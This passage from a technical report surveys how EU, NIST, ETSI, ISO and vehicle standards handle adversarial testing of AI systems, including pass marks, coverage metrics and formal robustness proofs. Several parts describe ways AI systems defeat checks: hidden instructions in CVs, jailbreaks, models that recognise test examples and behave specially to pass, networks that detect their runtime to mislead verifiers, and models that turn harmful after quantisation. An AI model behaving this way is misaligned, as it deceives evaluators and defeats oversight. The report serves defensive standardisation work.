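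JTC 21 uses "objective" in the second sense in a companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft is meant to work with prEN 18282, which has no risk management system of its own and whose findings go into the provider's overall process. If the provider of the CV system finds that hidden instructions succeed in 8% of attempts, it would probably have to judge that figure against a limit it had set itself.

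The drafts describe risk in slightly different ways, which could affect that judgement. A note in the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, links cybersecurity risk to harm to an organisation, as is common in information security. The risk management draft covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks that organisations face. When an applicant cheats the CV system, the employer may lose very little, while the honest applicants lose a fair chance at the job. The introduction to prEN 18282 also mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a careful provider would count the harm to other applicants, but a less careful one could cite the note to leave it out.

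The introduction also sets out principles for applying the draft. One is that some techniques are immature or unavailable for certain systems, so if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. For the CV system, that measure might be to have a recruiter read every application near the cut-off. This may protect applicants better than a weak filter, but it makes two products harder to compare by their test results.

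Another principle is that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. This limits what a buyer could conclude from a presumption of conformity. A system could follow the standard, be presumed to conform, and still fail against an attack published a month later. The draft has a subclause on which events in a system's life trigger testing, and its wording will determine whether a new attack is one of them.

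### The robustness standard

The standard for paragraph 4 has had a more confusing history. StandICT.eu's call for experts, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, shows that the Commission's request treats logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness as separate items. JTC 21 originally planned to cover them in a two-part standard, prEN 18229, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2.

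Part 2 seemed close to a public draft at the start of 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reported in February that the working group had dealt with the last requests for changes on 28 and 30 January and was about to send its final version to the Commission. This was the last step before the enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote.

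By July the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's quality portal, lists logging as Part 1, transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy as Part 4. Robustness has become Part 5. DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives that part's start date as 4 August 2026 and lists no draft. The five parts match the five items in the Commission's request.

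In the German catalogue, DIN's page for Part 2 still has the title "Accuracy and robustness" and lists a draft edition dated January 2027, but its abstract describes a document about transparency. Most likely JTC 21 gave the number to the transparency standard and the title is out of date. If so, the January draft will contain nothing on robustness. The material from the old Part 2 presumably still exists, so the working group for Part 5 may be able to reuse it.

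The delay does limited harm to adversarial testing, because prEN 18282 covers attacks. But Part 5 and prEN 18282 will have to be consistent. A provider may use almost the same procedure to measure the performance drop caused by fog and the drop caused by an attacker. If the two standards define the drop differently, the two figures will not be comparable.

| Text | Adversarial testing | Metric | Pass mark | Who judges |
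|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not mentioned, but systems must withstand attacks | None | An "appropriate" level; the provider sets thresholds under Article 9 | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Mandatory | None | None | The provider, under the AI Office's supervision |
| Code of Practice | One of several methods of evaluation | Depends on the risk | The company's own risk tiers | The company, often with outside evaluators; the AI Office supervises |
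| prEN 18282 (draft) | Has its own subclause | None in the headings | Has a subclause on acceptance criteria | As for Article 15 |
| prEN 18228 (draft) | Has a general clause on testing | The provider's risk criteria | Set by the provider | As for Article 15 |

### The timetable

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the new one of August 2025. In October they agreed on a faster procedure, which they explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can publish the standard without a formal vote. JTC 21 then deals with the comments from the enquiry in the next version.

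The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to go through this process, and it failed its enquiry. ETUC reported that too few national members supported the draft, that those members represented too small a share of the population, and that the draft drew 1,288 comments. JTC 21 worked through the comments and arranged a five-day meeting in March to settle disputes. The standard was ready by July, and its reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October.

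Because the quality management draft failed, its critics were heard before publication. If prEN 18282 passes, the shortcut may mean that a national body that finds a serious gap in the acceptance criteria has to wait for the second edition to get it fixed, while providers use the first. The main chance to correct the text is then the Commission's check before it cites the standard.

Legislators responded to the delays by moving the deadlines for providers. The European Union's amending regulation, 2026/1744, lists the late standards as one reason compliance with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and the regulation is dated 8 July. European Parliament Research gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with the dates in the regulation. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*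 (2026), a notice from the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, and the regulation was to enter into force three days later.

The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The cybersecurity standard could be ready in time. According to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *prEN 18282*, the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and is scheduled for publication on 12 January 2027. Even if publication slips by several months, the Commission could still cite the standard before December 2027.

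The schedule for robustness looks much tighter. The quality management standard took a little under a year to go from the start of its enquiry to the Official Journal. At the same pace, Part 5 would have to go to enquiry at about the end of 2026 to be available when the first duties begin. If the standard is late, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and also give a presumption of conformity. Without either, providers will have to choose and defend their own way of showing that their systems are robust enough.

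### One standard for every sector, or many

JTC 21's drafts are horizontal, meaning they apply both to a system that ranks job applicants and to one that controls a power station. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house research service, favours a small number of horizontal requirements. This fits the Act, which imposes the same list of requirements, from data quality to cybersecurity, on all high-risk systems. A provider that sells to hospitals and banks would have one set of rules to learn. JTC 21 has struggled over the past three years to finish even the horizontal standards, which is another argument for keeping the number small.

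Tamponi and colleagues (2025) want sector-specific standards and a regularly updated repository of test methods. The case for sector-specific pass marks is the same as for the ISO/IEC series. An 8% success rate for attacks using hidden instructions might be tolerable in a system that suggests training courses to employees, but would be alarming in one that controls a power station.

The repository would address the problem that attacks improve faster than committees can revise a standard. But it would create a legal difficulty, because the presumption of conformity comes from a text that the Commission has checked and cited. If a harmonised standard required providers to use whatever attacks the repository contained at the time, the repository's editors could tighten or loosen a legal test without any check by the Commission. If the repository were only advisory, a provider could ignore the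 newest attacks and keep the presumption. A possible compromise is to use the repository to show the state of the art, and to require providers to document why they left out any attack relevant to their system.

Standards could also be organized by type of technology. JTC 21 already has a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision systems, and is working with ISO/IEC on one for systems that process language. Similar documents on adversarial testing could specify attack budgets for images and ways of counting successful prompt injections for text. These technical details vary little between a hospital and a bank, so each sector would only need to set its own pass marks. This seems more workable than asking each sector to write its own test, although attacks on a complete product would still need tests that account for its surroundings.

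Under the amending regulation, the Commission can limit particular requirements of the AI Act for certain products if the law for their sector already provides equivalent protection. The robustness test for those products could then come from the sector's own rules, and the Commission would have to decide whether a test designed for machines or medical devices protects people against an attacker as well as the AI Act does.

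### Who takes part in the decisions

The experts who write acceptance criteria may work for companies whose systems will have to meet them. This is normal in standardisation because those companies have much of the knowledge, but it is also why it matters who took part. JTC 21 keeps its drafts confidential while it works on them. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the committee's experts and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafts the standards on risk and quality management. It also sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that standard-setting must follow the EU's rule-of-law principles, including transparency and the right to participate.

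The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration by the Commission. Two days later, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho nevertheless called for more openness in how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

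None of this shows that companies have weakened the robustness requirements. But if JTC 21 leaves a pass mark out of prEN 18282, outsiders will want to know whether the experts thought no figure could be justified or whether providers objected to the proposed figures. The first would be a scientific finding that other standards bodies could use, and the second would be a reason for the Commission to ask for a stricter text. Minutes and a published record of the comments would help outsiders tell which it was.

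## Guidance from NIST and ETSI, and standards for security and vehicles

Like JTC 21, other organisations have to decide whether to set a figure for resistance to attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ETSI, the European standardisation organisation for information and communications technology, have written about testing AI systems under attack. Neither has set a pass mark, and NIST gives several reasons why a good result supports only a limited conclusion. Standards for self-driving vehicles use test results differently, as evidence in a written argument that the vehicle is safe.

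### NIST's risk framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation first maps its system's risks and then measures them, which includes evaluating and documenting the system's security and resilience (item 2.7). The commentary in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, a copy of the item on a compliance website, lists adversarial examples, corrupted training data and model theft as common security concerns.

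This item specifies no method or metric, so a company could meet it with the 1,000-image test, a red-team exercise or perhaps a design review. NIST also does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation will accept to reach its objectives. The company whose classifier keeps 52% of its answers under attack therefore decides for itself whether that is enough, and no one is required to check its decision.

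NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Item 2.7 does not concern any of these topics.

### What NIST expects tests to miss

NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of adversarial machine-learning attacks and defences. In the latest edition, NIST (2025) warns that current evaluations may underestimate weaknesses that attackers could find with more time, resources or luck. Suppose a jailbreak works once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 200 attempts has about an 18% chance of seeing it work, and so will most likely report a success rate of zero. An attacker who automates 5,000 attempts has a more than 99% chance of at least one success.

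Some limits are mathematical. NIST cites a finding that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The finding does not establish how long the prompt is or how hard it is to find, which matters a great deal for security. Another result rules out a model-based detector that blocks every forbidden output. For classifiers, Florian Tramèr has shown that detecting adversarial examples is as hard in principle as classifying them correctly. This weakens the case for relying on a detector, which is an option in ISO/IEC's draft Part 3.

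A test could therefore never confirm that a system meets a pass mark of "no successful attacks". NIST still considers testing before release worthwhile, because it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers are able or willing to put in. If so, the effort a successful attack took is at least as informative as the success rate, and a standard could require both to be reported.

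NIST also finds that results from different papers often cannot be compared, because researchers make different assumptions and use different methods. It lists public benchmarks that would help, such as HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection against AI agents, but does not recommend a score for any of them. A buyer could ask two suppliers to run the same benchmark, but because it is public, the suppliers could also train their models on it.

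A defence also has to work against attacks that don't exist yet, so NIST wants researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. This work is slow. NIST observes that new defences often look very strong until someone tries an unforeseen attack. A supplier that must pass a test has even less reason than a researcher to look hard for an attack that would make it fail.

Setting a threshold for robustness alone can also favor a classifier that is less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose one classifier has 95% ordinary accuracy and 52% robust accuracy, while another has 88% and 60%. If a standard required 55% robust accuracy, only the second would pass, even though it makes more than twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. NIST recommends evaluating such properties together and comparing them on one chart, so that whoever chooses can see the tradeoffs.

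The tester also needs the version of the model that customers will receive. NIST warns that rounding errors can make a reduced-precision version, such as one for phones, easier to attack. Researchers have built language models that seem harmless at full precision but become harmful after conversion to a lower one, so a test of the original would miss the problem.

NIST suggests measures beyond adversarial testing for organisations that give models sensitive work. Developers can assume that an attacker will sometimes control a model's output, and can therefore limit what that output can do. For example, an email assistant might draft messages but need the user's approval to send them. This reduces the likely harm but not the attack success rate, so a pass mark based on that rate alone would not reflect the safer design. AI 100-2 deliberately leaves open how an organisation should weigh these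 factors when deciding whether to use a system.

### NIST's evaluation guidance in 2026

NIST has since turned to how organisations should design and report evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about benchmarks that a program runs and scores. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to state their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far from a score. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST announced a companion report on the statistics of benchmark results. Both documents would improve a test that uses a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, but they are less helpful for a red team that changes its approach after every failure, because its attempts are not a sample from any fixed set.

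In August NIST published a broader draft, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation states what it wants to learn, builds the assessment, takes the measurements and interprets the results. The comment period closed on 6 October.

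The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), a risk consultant, approves of this in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* and highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, a developer who trains a classifier against one attack until it passes may have improved little except the score. Marks is right about that danger, but an organisation can choose objectives that its system already meets, as it can under the ISO/IEC draft.

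NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, a draft outline from 2025, is also meant to give standards bodies a text they can develop further. It leaves specific test methods to an appendix because they are so varied and some are immature. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked NIST to make adversarial evaluation a foundation of the standard instead of an optional appendix. So companies don't always oppose adversarial testing, although a duty to test burdens them much less than a duty to reach a certain score.

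NIST's reluctance to set a figure may stem partly from doubts about single scores. Mark Przybocki, who heads its Information Access Division, told GovCIO Media & Research that one number is often not enough to describe an AI system's performance. ARIA, NIST's evaluation programme, combines tests of the model with red teaming and field tests.

### ETSI's baseline security standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) goes further than NIST's guidance because it contains requirements. ETSI adopted it in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It is a European standard, but the Commission has not cited it for the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

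Before patients use a chatbot that a hospital has bought, the developer must have tested it as part of a security assessment, and the hospital, as the system operator, must test it with the developer's support. Both must also design and implement the system to withstand adversarial attacks. The testing clauses don't mention such attacks, but either party would probably have to try some to show that the system withstands them.

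ETSI recommends, but does not require, that testers be independent and that developers share their findings with operators and repeat the security tests after a major update. Developers must test new releases, and a heavily updated model is arguably a new release, but a supplier in a hurry might read the text differently.

ETSI's standard requires AI systems to withstand attacks but doesn't say how well. Read literally, the requirement may be impossible to meet, given the limits that NIST describes. Elsewhere in the standard, ETSI accepts that AI systems will still carry a higher level of risk after an organisation has applied its controls, and it lets operators consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing those controls. The requirement presumably means reasonable resistance, which leaves the hospital to decide what is reasonable for patients.

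A companion specification, TS 104 216, may give assessors more help in checking that a system conforms. In January 2026 techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development. The same month ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008, a method for replacing occasional audits with continuous, automated assessment. This suits systems that change often, though somebody still has to add new attacks to the automated checks.

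### ETSI's catalogue of attacks

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. It covers how to design attacks, measure the progress of testing and decide whether a single test has failed. It covers only tests of machine-learning components, not tests of the complete product.

The main table in ETSI's guidance compares 20 attack techniques, 12 for testers who have the whole model and eight for testers who can only send it inputs. ETSI rates the one-step fast gradient sign method as quick to compute but low in quality, meaning that the altered image is relatively far from the original. It rates projected gradient descent as medium in quality, and the Carlini–Wagner attack as slow but very high in quality.

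The Carlini–Wagner attack has no upper limit on how much it may change an input, and ETSI concludes that it always finds an adversarial example. Its success rate is therefore 100% against strong and weak classifiers alike, so a standard that set a maximum success rate without a perturbation budget would fail them all. Testers who use this attack have to report how large a change it needed.

The list also reflects the report's age, since it contains no jailbreaks or prompt injections. A company with a language model would have to look for these elsewhere, for instance in AI 100-2.

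ETSI also warns that testers need to make sure the system does not recognise the test's adversarial examples and switch to special behaviour to pass. Cars in the diesel emissions scandal did something similar. The risk grows if testers reuse a database of known examples, a practice that ETSI considers justifiable because an example made for one model often fools another.

Deciding whether a test has failed can be hard when nobody knows the right answer in advance. One method is to give the same input to a second system and treat any disagreement as a fault, but ETSI cautions that the second system has errors of its own. The problem is worse for adversarial examples because they transfer from one system to another. If an image fools both systems in the same way, their outputs agree and the tester records a pass.

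### What a coverage score measures

Software testers have long measured how much of a program's code their tests run. TR 104 066 describes similar measures for neural networks. A network consists of many neurons, small units that each produce a number, called an activation, for every input. In k-multisection coverage, the tester records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron during training and divides that range into k equal sections. Then:

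coverage = sections that at least one test input reaches ÷ (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a network has two neurons, and the range of each neuron in training is divided into five equal sections. Neuron A ranged from 0 to 10, so each of its sections is 2 wide. Neuron B ranged from 0 to 5, so each of its sections is 1 wide.

| Test input | Activation of A | Section of A | Activation of B | Section of B |
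|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 5 | 4.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 3 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 4 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 4 | 3.8 | 4 |

The first three inputs reach three sections of A and two of B, so coverage is 5 out of 10, or 50%. All six inputs together reach every section, for 100% coverage.

A buyer learns very little about security from this. The six inputs could be ordinary photographs that the network labels correctly, so a tester can reach full coverage without attempting an attack. The measure also treats each neuron separately. Two neurons with five sections each have 25 possible combinations, and six inputs can reach at most six of them. An attack may work by producing an unusual combination, such as a high value of A with a low value of B, that no test input came close to producing.

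The score also depends on k. With ten sections per neuron, the same six inputs reach five sections of A and six of B, and coverage falls from 100% to 55%. An input that pushed A to 12 would not raise coverage, because 12 lies outside the training range. ETSI lists another measure, neuron boundary coverage, for values outside that range.

The ETSI report defines simple neuron coverage as the number of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for *all* the test inputs. Under this definition, adding an input can only lower coverage or leave it unchanged, so coverage can't measure testing progress. Testers usually count a neuron once any input activates it. If a standard adopted ETSI's definition, two laboratories could interpret it differently and report opposite trends from the same tests.

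ETSI advises testers not to rely on coverage alone, citing Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), who found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. For deciding when to stop testing, it prefers direct measures of robustness together with a goal set beforehand. One such measure is the largest change to an input that leaves the network's answer the same, though ETSI admits that calculating this for every possible input can be infeasible for large networks. Coverage is still useful for finding parts of a network that the tests have hardly exercised, but it is not a good basis for a pass mark.

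### ISO/IEC work on threats and red teaming

The joint committee on information security, rather than SC 42, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, which it circulated as a draft international standard in 2025. The document explains threats specific to AI systems, such as evasion and data poisoning, and how organisations can detect and reduce them. Because it is guidance, it sets no minimum score. A company could use it to choose the attacks for a test, follow a procedure from ISO/IEC 24029-3, and have its own managers set the minimum score.

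The red-teaming project, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, belongs to a series on testing AI and was still at an early stage in June 2026. Red teaming is hard to standardise because two skilled teams may attack the same chatbot in different ways and find different faults. A specification could still require each team to record how long it spent, what access it had to the system, its members' skills and what it counted as a success. A buyer could then judge whether a team that reported "no serious faults found" had tested for an afternoon or for three months.

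### Standards for vehicles

Vehicle engineers treat an altered road sign differently depending on whether someone altered it deliberately. The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise although every part works as designed, such as a camera system misreading a dirty sign. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. ISO 21448 therefore applies when snow hides part of a stop sign, but tape that a vandal sticks over the same part is a matter for security engineering.

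A car's network can't distinguish deliberate tampering from accidental obstruction. An adversarial search may be useful to both security and safety teams, because a pattern of tape that makes the network miss a stop sign may point to a pattern of snow or stickers that would do the same. ISO 21448 calls for developers to reduce unknown hazardous situations as well as known ones, and a deliberate search is one way to find the unknown ones. The search produces a list of situations to investigate, and its success rate adds little to that list because snow isn't placed to cause errors.

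ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends vehicle safety engineering to AI components. Developers derive requirements for the component, including its robustness, from what the whole vehicle must do safely, and must then show with a reasoned argument and evidence that the component meets them. The main requirement of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a product is acceptably safe for a particular use. An independent assessor examines the case, but the standard sets no numerical pass mark for driving performance.

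| Document | Adversarial testing | Metric | Pass mark | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | A possible way to evaluate security | None | None; the organisation sets its risk tolerance | The organisation |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Recommended for new defences | None prescribed; lists benchmarks | None | Left open |
| NIST AI 200-2 (draft) | Depends on the organisation's objectives | Chosen by the organisation | No standard one | The organisation |
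| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security testing is mandatory, but the attacks are left open | None | None | Developer and operator; independent testers recommended |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Describes methods, requires nothing | Coverage and robustness measures | The tester's own goal | The tester |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | Guidance only | None prescribed | None | The organisation |
| ISO 21448 | Attacks are out of scope | Chosen by the developer | The developer's acceptance criteria | The developer |
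| ISO/PAS 8800 | Depends on the component's safety requirements | Chosen by the developer | The developer's requirements | The developer |
| UL 4600 | Depends on the safety case | Chosen by the developer | No numerical one | The developer, then an independent assessor |

### How a safety case uses a score

Suppose tape on stop signs makes a car's camera network miss them in 48% of tests. A standard that requires 90% robust accuracy would fail the network on that result alone. In a safety case, the developer has to explain what the car does when the network misses a sign. The car might also have a map that shows 98% of stop signs, and might stop if either the network or the map shows one. If the two fail independently, the car misses about 1% of the altered signs (0.48 × 0.02).

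The assessor's most useful question is whether the failures are independent. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is probably missing from the map. The map gives no protection for such signs, and the car misses 48% of them when someone has altered them. The developer then has to add a safeguard, keep the car away from roadworks or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A single pass mark for the network would not have revealed this weakness, and a network with a much better score would still have it to some degree.

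A safety case is also easier to update as attacks improve. If a new method fools the camera in 58% of tests, the estimate for signs on the map's route rises from 0.96% to 1.16%, provided the independence assumption still holds. The developer can reconsider the argument without abruptly reclassifying the car from safe to unsafe. This works only if someone keeps testing and revises the case when the results change.

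The main danger with a safety case is that people who already believe a product is safe will write it to confirm that belief. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had fatally undermined the work on its safety case. The review also found that a careful safety case should have caught the hazard.

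Safety cases are also hard to compare. Two carmakers may use different attacks, safeguards and definitions of acceptable risk, so a buyer cannot rank their vehicles by reading the arguments. A vehicle standard could help by requiring every safety case to include results from one common test, with a fixed set of altered road signs and stated limits on the attacker. Each carmaker would still have to argue what its result means for its own car.

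## What mathematical proofs of robustness can establish

Formal verification can prove, for a particular input, that no attack within the perturbation budget will change a classifier's answer. ISO/IEC 24029-2 has rules for organising this verification, but whether the results could support a pass mark depends on how the proofs work and which networks they cover.

### A proof for two inputs

For a classifier F, an image x and a budget ε, a robustness certificate is a proof that

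F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x

Nobody could check this by trying every x′, so the proof has to cover them all at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and even if each could take only two values, there would be 2³⁰⁷² versions to test.

A very small classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose a machine takes two sensor readings, a and b, and accepts a part if the margin 2a − b is above zero. At a = b = 1 the margin is 1. If an attacker may move each reading by up to ε, the most harmful choice is to lower a to 1 − ε and raise b to 1 + ε:

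worst margin = 2(1 − ε) − (1 + ε) = 1 − 3ε

This is positive for every ε below one third, so no attack within such a budget can make the machine reject the part.

For a whole test set, the usual score is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and the tester can prove robust. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound. In the 1,000-image example, the classifier still got 520 images right under attack. If a verifier can prove that 350 of those are robust, the true robust accuracy on the test set lies between 35% and 52%. The other 170 images are unresolved, with neither a successful attack nor a proof of robustness.

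### From two inputs to a network

Interval bound propagation starts with the range of values each input can take, works out the range that each neuron in the first layer can reach, and uses those ranges to do the same for each later layer. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) describes the result as a box around each layer's values, which takes only two passes through the network to compute. If the lowest possible score for the right class is above the highest possible score for every other class, this proves that the network classifies every input within those ranges correctly.

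The boxes are often too large. Suppose the sorting machine calculates its margin in two steps, first u = a + b and v = a − b, and then 0.5u + 1.5v, which simplifies to the same formula as before, 2a − b. With ε = 0.3, each reading lies between 0.7 and 1.3, so u lies between 1.4 and 2.6 and v between −0.6 and 0.6. The lowest values give 0.5 × 1.4 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.2, so the proof fails, although the true worst margin is 0.1. The method combines two cases that can't occur together, since u is lowest when b is 0.7 and v is lowest when b is 1.3.

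The tester could simplify the formula in this example, but not in a real network, which has a nonlinear step between layers, such as replacing negative values with zero. The errors therefore usually grow from layer to layer. Interval bounds are "sound", meaning that whatever they prove is true, but these errors keep them from being "complete", because they can't prove some true properties.

One remedy is to split the range of b and calculate each part separately. With four equal slices, the lowest margins are 0.475, 0.325, 0.175 and 0.025, all positive, so the decision is safe. But halving the range of every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers have to choose their splits carefully. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast in the worst case as networks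 grow.

The other remedy is to train the network so that the boxes stay small. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be quite weak for ordinary networks but become tight with suitable training. This remedy has limits for networks with one hidden layer that must switch back and forth between two answers. A lemma in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the more switches the task needs, the looser the interval bounds must become, however the developer trains the network.

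### The networks that verifiers can handle

The best evidence on the size of network that verifiers can handle comes from a yearly competition whose organisers run every team's verifier on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with a method related to interval bounds but tighter. In the main track, it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Its results on five sets of networks show that progress is uneven.

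| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGGNet16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

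A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove robust. The winner completed proofs for all 18 problems on the 138-million-parameter network, but in some of them the attacker could change only a single pixel. The vision transformers are almost 2,000 times smaller and have an architecture related to that of language models. More than a third of the problems on them remained unresolved at an attack budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The benchmark's designers had left out the easiest images, which raised that share.

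Proofs at the full CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 are possible for networks trained for the purpose, but those networks lose accuracy. One network in the competition classifies 57.2% of ordinary images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The verifier ran out of time on another 1.3% of the images, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.5% and 36.8%. At a budget of 2/255, a similar network classifies 83.5% of ordinary images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0%.

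Verification tools can also be unreliable. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks. These proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with adversarial examples and warned that it might not expose faulty verifiers. ACT had ten wrong or unsupported results elsewhere. An assessor who accepts a certificate is therefore trusting the verifier's code as well as the mathematics. The organisers eventually want the tools to output their proofs so that a separate program can check them.

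The network in a proof also usually differs from the one in the product, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that use such differences to detect the hardware and software they run on and change their behaviour. These networks misled every verifier tested. This takes deliberate tampering, but a conformity assessment has to allow for a supplier who would do it to pass. The assessor would need to know the product's number format and order of operations, and use a verifier that accounts for them.

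### Larger networks and language models

Developers can also build a network so that each certificate takes only one ordinary run, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). The method in ISO/IEC's draft Part 3 estimates L, the fastest rate at which the top class's lead can shrink. A developer can instead limit the rate of every layer. These rates multiply, so ten layers with a rate of 2 allow a total of 1,024, but limiting each layer to a rate of 1 keeps the total at no more than 1.

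For years, most networks of this kind had fewer than 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. It leaves out attention, the mechanism at the centre of transformers, because there is no simple limit on how fast attention's output can change as its input changes. The method therefore does not carry over directly to today's language models.

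The number of possible inputs is a further problem for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, or word pieces, allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about every prompt up to a given length becomes infeasible unless the prompts have structure the verifier can use.

Researchers have therefore proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the behaviour of attention in individual early layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks, for a specified set of 1,280 prompts. Neither result is close to proving that no jailbreak works.

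The competition includes a text problem, in which a network of about 4,000 parameters sorts sentences, such as medical questions to a chatbot. The winner settled all 1,080 cases. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only a limited range for each number, so a rewording whose numbers fall outside those ranges has no guarantee.

### Randomised smoothing

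Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided analysing a large network by changing how it is used. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the classifier on all of them. It outputs the most common answer, and the guarantee applies to the result of this vote.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the top answer has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, where p is above one half. Then no change shorter than the following radius can alter the vote:

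radius = σΦ⁻¹(p)

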